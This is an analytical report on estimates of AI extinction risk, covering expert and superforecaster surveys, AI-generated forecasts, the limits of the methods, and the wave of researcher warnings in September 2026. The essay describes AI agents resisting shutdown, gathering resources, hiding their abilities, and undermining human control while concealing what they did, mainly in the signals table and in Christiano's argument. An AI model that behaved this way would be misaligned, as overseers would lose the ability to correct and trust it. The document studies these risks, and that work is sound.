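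The superforecasters expected to learn most from whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, with experts then judging that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of another such disaster. Their second most informative question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030. The experts also rated this the most informative of the 2030 questions. Across all periods, the experts expected to learn most from whether anyone had built an aligned AGI by 2070.

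The answers to that last question show that the same evidence can move people in opposite directions. If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have reasoned that if there were no aligned AGI by then, there would probably be no AGI at all. People might therefore still disagree about the risk after a sign that everyone could see.

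Both groups gave fairly high scores to a "power-seeking" incident, in which developers have to disable an expensive AI system after it hacks computers, gathers resources or does something similar. The Hugging Face breach resembles this, though it may not meet all of the study's conditions. The experts had put the chance of such an incident by 2050 at 54% and would on average multiply their extinction estimate by 1.4 if it happened. The superforecasters gave it 38% and would multiply theirs by 2.4. People usually learn less from events they already expect.

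The experts also expected to learn about nine times as much from the questions for 2040 to 2070 as from those for 2030. The signs they would find most convincing might therefore come after the danger, particularly since the interviews suggested that people who saw more risk also tended to expect faster progress.

These rankings are uncertain. On average, superforecasters would have raised their estimate of the risk 13-fold if people were locked out of essential services, but this came mostly from one person who would have gone from 0.1% to 10%. None of the differences between individual questions' average scores was statistically significant, and nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts about events decades away. The study has stronger evidence that popular questions are often uninformative. Superforecasters rated its 2030 questions nine times as informative, on average,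 as widely followed AI questions on forecasting websites, such as whether an AI would pass a particular version of the Turing test.

Waiting for the most convincing sign would be dangerous if that sign is a million deaths. The AI Futures Project compares the problem with early March 2020, when some people thought preparing for COVID-19 was too speculative because nobody had shown that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. The project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. But people often have to act while a sign is still ambiguous, so it helps to know in advance how each one could be misleading.

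| Signal | What it would show | How early it would appear | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more AI research, and the work gets faster | The feedback loop is getting stronger | Probably years ahead, but only months if progress starts to sustain itself | Companies rate themselves; the gains may be limited to AI software |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | It has a particular dangerous ability | Before release, if developers test early enough | The developer may redefine the threshold; the model may hide its ability |
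| Agents gather resources or resist shutdown during ordinary work | A tendency to escape control, with some ability to do so | Early if systems are clumsy, late or never if they hide it well | A faulty test can cause an incident; fewer incidents may mean better concealment |
| Experts agree that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and cheap | People could cause extinction without an AI that acts alone | Possibly before anyone tries to make one | Experts may be wrong about the biology, or AI may add little |
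| Essential services cannot run without AI | People are losing the practical ability to switch it off | Probably years ahead, as organisations lose skilled staff | Wide use may involve only advice; legal control may hide real dependence |
| Robots, power stations and chip factories run without people | AI could survive without human labour | Probably years ahead, because construction is slow and visible | AI may already have control by then; a human attacker would not need any of this |
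| AI causes mass deaths and governments fail to respond | Great harm is possible and institutions cannot prevent a repeat | Late, perhaps too late | The cause may be unclear; the absence of such a disaster proves little |

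## What probabilities do researchers and forecasters give, and have they moved?

The clearest signs of danger may come late or never, so any estimate made now has to rely on people's judgment. These judgments span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99% and Elon Musk puts it at around 20%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

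Surveys and forecasting projects are more useful than a list of famous people's estimates because they put the same question to many people. In 2023 the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers about this kind of outcome again in December 2024. The 1,489 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

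FRI sought more considered answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote out their reasons, debated in teams and revised their forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so FRI gave participants credit for predicting what others would say. The expert and superforecaster medians described earlier come from this tournament.

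The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also surveys a standing panel in waves. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a wave from May and June 2026 that asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

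The newest series of forecasts is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, is part of the project. Harford reported its first figures in the *Financial Times* on September 23, 2026.

Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a recent interview that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high.

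| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Forecast window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median AI expert 12%, median superforecaster 2.1% |
| The same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median AI expert 3%, median superforecaster 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
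| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None reported | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| FRI's expert panel, May 19 to June 10, 2026, for slow AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| The same panel, for rapid AI progress | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
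| AIRO's AI forecasters, September 2026 | AI kills about 10% of humanity | By 2030 and 2050 | Below 0.5% and below 5% |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | None stated | About 50% |

The only group forecast of extinction by itself is also the oldest. It closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why the estimates differ so much

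A journalist could accurately have reported from the 2023 survey that AI researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe (the median) or a one-in-six chance (the mean). The mean was three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The later survey was just as divided. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of its respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

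People often lose the time window when they repeat a forecast. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade, which ends in 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later turns this into a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same change. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%. If the hazard rate doubled every year, it would be about 0.2%.

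The conditions attached to a forecast can matter as much as its time window. The experts on FRI's panel gave five times as much risk under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as much for 2030. A reader who wants one overall number has to decide how likely each scenario is. Ignoring everything between the two scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would combine the panel's 10% and 2% for 2100 into 4%. Someone with the opposite expectation would get 8% from the same figures.

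The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament also depended on how much AI progress they assumed. When FRI told them to assume that developers would build AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. Their headline figure was therefore low partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive, so it doesn't suit a reader who no longer doubts this.

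The answer format can matter even more. FRI also surveyed the public about the risk of human extinction. When the questionnaire asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave different example probabilities, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Few respondents can have had a settled opinion before they were asked. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director acknowledged that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and said the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

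Experts may be vulnerable to this too. Four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk listed in the tournament's background material were exactly 5%. This could have drawn participants towards that number, but it can't have determined their answers, because the superforecasters had the same material and ended up below 0.4%.

The results also depend on who takes part. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the later survey responded. If the others would have averaged 3%, the mean for the whole group would be 4.5% instead of 18%. Nobody knows what the others think, and they might be just as worried, but a large number of answers does not make up for a low response rate. The tournament had a related problem, because about 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard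 AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

Interviews with insiders are even more selective. Nanda and Irving appeared in a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports, and Palisade openly acknowledges, that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that safety teams are overrepresented, and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. The series is good evidence that some people who know the technology well are very worried, but it does not show how common that worry is inside the companies.

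Small groups of forecasters can also give very different estimates. The Irish Times mentions nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes a search for a combined forecast that readers could adopt. The search turned up several, some of which differed by more than a factor of ten. The post's author decided to trust a personal estimate of 50% instead, while calling it poorly thought out.

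Differences in method do not account for all of the disagreement. In a separate FRI study, discussed in the section on updating, worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12% (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The 2026 panel was asked how likely AI was to cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore considered serious harm from AI at least as likely as experts did. In the tournament, the two groups differed mainly about whether the harm could grow to a vast scale, and the gap between them was wider for extinction than for the death of a tenth of humanity.

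The panel's written reasons support the same conclusion. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar disagreement with the AI Futures Project about warning time.

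Neither group has a strong enough record on this subject to settle which one to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years, and they have done worse on AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some forecasting researchers consider these misses a single case of bad luck, because AI abilities tend to rise together and a forecaster who is wrong about one will be wrong about many. Even so, underestimating progress is a serious weakness because the risk estimate depends heavily on how fast AI advances.

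Experts know more about AI, but forecasting extinction also involves forecasting wars, governments and disease. In the tournament, the experts who were best at predicting other participants' answers often gave risks about ten times lower than the experts as a whole. That is a reason to lower one's estimate, but only a little, because someone who is good at predicting colleagues' opinions may still be bad at predicting what AI will do.

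### Estimates from AI systems

AIRO's forecasts are harder to ignore than they would have been a year or two ago. In July 2026 FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, meaning that the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that makes AI forecasters, describes them as very hard to beat but warns that recent tournaments were more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

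The AI forecasters' good record comes mostly from questions that resolve soon. FRI's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the forecasters remained unproven on, among other things, forecasts over decades, forecasts of AI progress, and conditional forecasts, which ask what will happen if something else does. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. AIRO's estimate for 2050 is a long-range forecast that depends on AI progress, so a good record on elections is especially weak evidence of its accuracy.

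Unlike most p(doom) estimates, AIRO also covers much smaller disasters, down to the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people will be able to check some of those forecasts within a few years. Harford says we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses. If AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters proved accurate, its forecasts of larger ones would deserve more trust, though not complete trust, because software errors that cost a billion pounds have different causes from an AI takeover.

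Kauk took a simpler approach and asked ordinary language models for their p(doom). On November 6, 2026, he sent them the question from the 2023 survey, word for word, and got usable answers from 241 models by 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, and the most likely cause. Kauk asked every model five times at each of its settings for reasoning length.

The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers' 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. Newer models did not give higher or lower estimates than older ones, but they agreed with each other more closely. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model at the lowest prices gave about 7%, and one at the highest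 prices gave 13%. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate but raised the upper end of its range.

The models learned from much the same human writing, including published surveys of experts, and developers then trained them further to answer in certain ways, so their answers shouldn't be read as 241 new experts agreeing on 10%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

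A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* answers have the same spread and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent answers. With *n* = 241 and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.99. In other words, the 241 models would be worth about two independent opinions, and adding a thousand more models would hardly help. Surveys of people have a milder version of the same problem, since AI researchers read the same papers and hear one another's estimates.

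Kauk leaves open whether the more capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities that the other models lack. This could explain the link with price, but so could more expensive models having learned more of the literature on AI risk. He suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether it still answers 10%.

### Have the estimates moved?

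Measuring a change in opinion requires asking similar people the same question at different times. Few of the numbers above were collected this way.

In the two surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds. If answers varied as much in the later survey as in the earlier one, chance alone would produce a difference in means of about this size roughly one time in twenty. Small changes in the wording or in who responded could also explain the rise in the mean. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

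AI Impacts collected the answers behind the new median of 10% in December 2024, about nineteen months before the Hugging Face breach. It published them in September 2026, when AI risk was all over the news, so readers could easily have mistaken the rise for a response to that summer's events.

FRI has surveyed its panel in nine waves, but these do not form a series of risk estimates because the subject changes from wave to wave. Recent waves covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and the timing of advanced AI. Experts in both FRI's 2022 tournament and its 2026 panel were asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, but the results are not directly comparable, because different people answered and the 2022 question was not tied to a scenario. The median AI expert gave 12% in 2022, while the 2026 panel's experts gave 10% even for rapid progress. We can't tell from these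 figures whether experts became less worried or FRI surveyed a less worried group.

Individuals who repeat their estimates avoid that problem, although one person's change of mind says little about anyone else's. The blogger Liam Robins gave a p(doom) of 3.38% in mid-2025 and 17.42% in August 2026 (Robins, 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). A fivefold rise in about a year suggests that his estimates are much less precise than their two decimal places imply. Hinton's estimate has hardly changed. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10%, the bottom of the range he had already been giving, was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

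Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved more clearly. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, brought forward his median date, previously late 2029, for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming work of an AI company. By November, the project expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

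Evidence that superhuman AI will arrive sooner can raise the risk in the near term without raising the risk over the whole century. Suppose someone believes that superhuman AI, whenever it arrives, has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe soon afterwards. If new evidence raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2035 from 30% to 70%, the risk by 2035 rises from 6% to 14%. But if they were already 95% sure that it would arrive by 2100, and still are, the risk by 2100 stays at 19%.

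In practice the two are probably linked. People who expect AI to arrive sooner also expect less time to make it safe, which could raise the 20% itself. The panel's higher risk estimates under rapid progress are consistent with this. Someone who now expects advanced AI several years earlier should usually raise their risk estimate for the next ten years by a lot and their estimate for the century by much less.

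None of these sources has risk estimates from both just before and just after September 2026. The researchers' survey dates from 2024. FRI's panel closed on June 10, and FRI planned to ask about the benefits of AI in the next wave. Harford's column gives a single AIRO reading, from September. Kauk's test took place in November and had no earlier round. He compared older and newer models by release date, which doesn't show whether any model's answer changed over time. Irving gave his 50% in October, but there is no earlier figure from him to show whether he changed his mind. When Bloomberg tried in September to tell its readers how likely they were to die because of AI, its best evidence was still FRI's polling from the spring, according to a Greek reprint, Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

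AIRO might fill this gap in future. Asking the same AI forecasters the same question every week is inexpensive, and the answers could show whether their estimates shift the next time public opinion does. But developers keep replacing the underlying models, so AIRO would have to keep some old ones running to separate the effect of the news from the effect of a new model.

### Do the numbers have a valid method behind them?

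Narayanan and Kapoor think p(doom) estimates are too poorly grounded for changes in them to mean much. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in 2026, they argue that such estimates make vague intuitions look rigorous. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence in the debate about AI.

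The most common way to justify a probability to a sceptic is induction, or reasoning from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. No reference class is perfect, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing one is harder for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, so someone forecasting a Greek exit then could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency, and each would have led to a different probability.

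Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model of how something works. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he knows the man is searching a set of six busts, one by one, for a jewel. Astronomers can combine such reasoning with past observations to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, because asteroids obey known physical laws. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how societies and future AI systems will behave.

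*AI Survival Stories* (2026), a paper by philosophers, classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses that classification to roughly estimate p(doom). This kind of argument improves on a bare number because it makes its assumptions visible, but the result is very sensitive to them. For example, if any of four things could save humanity, a catastrophe requires all four to fail. The risk is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, and about 41% if each has an 80% chance. Few people could justify choosing 50% over 80% for even one of the four.

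That leaves subjective judgment, the basis for nearly all the estimates in this debate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, owes the people who would have benefited a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such a reason. They don't object to researchers collecting estimates or accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan advises FRI's panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

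Others doubt the forecasters' motives as well as their methods. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that what people want affects what they predict, and that for some a frightening forecast may be partly a marketing strategy. She thinks the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". Harford adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as starting a conversation, attracting attention or building a reputation. He asks whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin serious discussion of AI risk or to avoid it.

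Karger responds, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, whether or not they write them down. Legislators who hold hearings on extinction risk, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to deserve their time. Critics can challenge that assumption only if someone states it. With a published figure, they can at least say that it is ten times too high and explain why. Karger compares FRI's work with surveys of professional economic forecasters, which since the 1960s have shown how expectations change.

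Even people who object to giving probabilities make judgments of likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments must set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion, which is a judgment of likelihood made without a reference class or a theory. Véliz makes one too when she says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the forecasters who gave far higher figures. Refusing to give a number makes the judgment harder to see, because one reader may take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another may take it to mean 50%.

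But Karger's argument for stating one's beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs can be trusted. He agrees with critics that there is less evidence for the usefulness of subjective forecasts of this kind than for that of weather forecasts. He also agrees that an unexplained number from an anonymous group is of little use to a policymaker, who is better served by analysts who can describe the mechanism. The analogy with economic forecasts is also limited, because economists find out every few months whether they were right and people forecasting extinction do not.

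A sensible way to use the estimates is to ask which decisions would stay the same across the whole plausible range. The tournament's superforecasters were among the least worried groups, yet even their 0.38% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected loss of about 30 million lives. That risk, or any higher one, would justify inexpensive precautions such as outside testing of new models. But a worldwide halt to AI development lasting decades would have large enough downsides that a person who believed 0.38% and a person who believed 50% could reasonably reach opposite conclusions, so the weakness of the estimates matters much more for that decision.

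The cheap precautions are also easier to justify with the kind of reasons Narayanan and Kapoor demand. A government that wanted to require better monitoring of AI agents could cite the Hugging Face breach and would not need to mention p(doom).

Low estimates also need care, because they may already assume that governments will take precautions. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1% because they expect governments to act, that 1% is not a reason for governments to do nothing. One reader of Hanania's article noted that some optimistic forecasters must be expecting governments to ban or restrict the technology. The 2026 panel partly supports this, since its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

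## Why did public warnings of extinction surge in September 2026?

Most of the warnings in September 2026 expressed old beliefs more bluntly and to a far larger audience, though a few influential people had also become more worried over the summer. No survey asked researchers about extinction both just before and just after that month, so polling cannot show whether the alarm came from a change in their beliefs. However, earlier public statements show that several of the people giving warnings had been discussing the danger for years.

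### The months before

Researchers had been resigning and issuing warnings for three years without causing a public panic. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Hinton left Google in 2023 over safety fears, and that Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, saying the company was not pursuing superintelligence responsibly. Jan Leike left OpenAI the same year, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned and said the world was in "peril". That same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so public pressure on it to be more cautious can't have been very strong.

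The two probabilities repeated in the online panic had also been in circulation at least five weeks earlier. On August 6, *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) gave Hinton's figure of 10–20% and Amodei's of 25%. It also reported that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, considered the risk "not zero" but called numerical estimates "just guessing".

### The week of September 8

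Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of September 8, Pacific time. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarises the rest of Coxon's argument. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt compelled to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face breach had made an agreement easier. He also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Forlini's objection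 that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do is therefore too harsh.

Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the post about the end of the decade, judging by the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track for one. Anthropic could hardly dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled departing employee once the head of its alignment science had publicly agreed with him. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

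Within hours, Stanciuc (2026) reported the resignation and the reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. On September 9, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and published his own warning. That night, Coxon told CNN that he was more afraid of people using AI to make AI more intelligent than of what models could already do. By September 10, Zeteo had collected warnings from nine researchers and executives.

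On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Musk quickly agreed. According to Noahpinion, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. Donald Trump resisted calls for a slowdown.

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). That implies about 6 million views for Leike. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) had described the posts three days earlier as "seen by 100 million people", but the number of views can exceed the number of people, since someone who read all seven posts could account for seven views.

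### October and November

In October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still saw "strong momentum", citing another resignation, by David Robinson, and a day of testimony in New York City. He also mentioned that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, and complained that opponents were attacking people and groups in AI safety, above all effective altruists.

Well-known writers had begun to argue at length about the warnings. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and he argued in an open letter that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander's October 6 reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". The two still disagreed eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation,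 when Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguished AI safety from "AI doom".

### Had the speakers changed their minds?

Coxon wrote mainly about what other people believed. He said that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. In the posts that drew the most attention, he described fears his colleagues already had but did not say when he came to share them.

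Hubinger also described a belief that he and his colleagues already held. He co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that described deceptive alignment, so he had been studying the danger for at least seven years. His reply doesn't show whether his estimate had recently risen. His admission that Anthropic had no plan is more informative than his 10% estimate, because he leads the research that would have to produce a plan.

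Christiano had changed his mind, at least about timing. He had already written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

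These figures imply that the yearly risk rises: after 4% in the first year, it would have to be about 5.9% in each of the next two years for the total to reach 15%. They don't show that Christiano now considers an AI takeover more likely overall, because his earlier estimate of 22% had no comparable three-year window. The figures are also for takeover, not extinction. If Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction applied here, a 15% risk of takeover would mean a risk of extinction just under 4%. Christiano presents the numbers as his subjective beliefs and does not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

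Christiano argues, first, that AI could soon automate AI research. Within six months of full automation, he writes, there could be more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He is very unsure when full automation will come and thinks it could take several months to several years. Second, he argues that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He had long considered this possible in theory, and he thinks the recent incidents suggest it is no longer only theoretical.

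He published the statement less than a day after Coxon's thread but did not mention Coxon. OpenAI is unlikely to have arranged a board appointment that quickly, so he had probably reached his view before the surge began.

In a passage that Noahpinion quotes from his essay, Amodei says that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He cited the Hugging Face breach and the prospect of AI improving itself without human help. His 25% estimate may not have risen, since he could have kept the same estimate of the danger but lost confidence in the existing plan for dealing with it.

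Alex Turner explains in *why i left google deepmind* (2026) that he left because of Google's weak restrictions in a contract with the Pentagon. His post responding to Coxon could suggest that he resigned over extinction risk, because it said both that he had left in June and that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. He was already worried about extinction, and his job had been to work out how to prevent it. His departure is evidence about Google's military work and shouldn't count as another resignation over extinction.

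### Why talk can spread faster than belief

People sometimes hide what they want or believe because speaking openly would harm them. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In his account, a person speaks once enough others have done so to make it feel safe. Suppose ten researchers have the same fear. One will speak whatever happens, another will speak after one person has, a third after two have, and so on. Once the first speaks, the other nine follow. But if the second researcher waits for two people instead of one, the first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent. A small difference in one person's caution determines whether one researcher speaks or all ten do, even though nobody's beliefs about AI have changed.

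thezvi calls the events of autumn 2026 a "preference cascade", and the pattern partly fits. If hidden beliefs were coming out, the people who spoke after Coxon should have described fears they already had. They did. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Turner made a similar claim about researchers in general.

But the belief was already public. Executives had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Amodei had given a journalist his 25% estimate, and large surveys had found that many researchers were worried. If employees had been hiding something, it was more likely how afraid they were and how little confidence they had in their employers' plans. Kuran's theory also implies that once warnings are popular in a workplace, colleagues who think the danger is small may keep quiet, so a run of similar statements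 can make people seem more united than they are.

The theory does not explain why this resignation spread when Sharma's had not. Noahpinion admits not knowing why, but suggests that the Hugging Face breach, AI's recent solution of a famous problem in mathematics, or a growing sense that AI had become much cleverer may have contributed. Any of these could have made people more willing to speak or to listen.

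Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process in 1999, the availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of it. News coverage makes it easier to think of, so more people worry and talk about it, which gives journalists a reason to cover it again. Social pressure adds to the effect, because people who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid looking callous.

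The first half of this process clearly happened in September, when outlets repeated Hubinger's figure and revived older ones from Hinton, Musk and Amodei. It is much less certain that repetition made the public think extinction was more likely, because view counts measure attention and many people may have watched without believing. Axios adds that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, which would have made them more receptive. Repetition also doesn't explain well what the researchers said, since they had been hearing about the danger for years and could have learned little from a week of headlines.

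A third process is selection, in which a frightening statement from an important person spreads further than a careful one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know what his probabilities were for "literal extinction", though he thought AI could go badly in several ways and called the pace of development terrifying. When Zeteo collected the posts, Wolfe's had 506,000 views and Hubinger's had 40.2 million, about 80 times as many. Hubinger is more senior and had posted three hours earlier, so the number in his post can't account for the whole difference. But Zeteo then included Wolfe among nine experts under a headline saying that AI "could kill us all very soon", which he had not said.

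Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, was more cautious. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of thinking inside the two companies disturbing and plausible.

### Was it fear marketing?

Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising. Axios reported that critics saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public weeks later, at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

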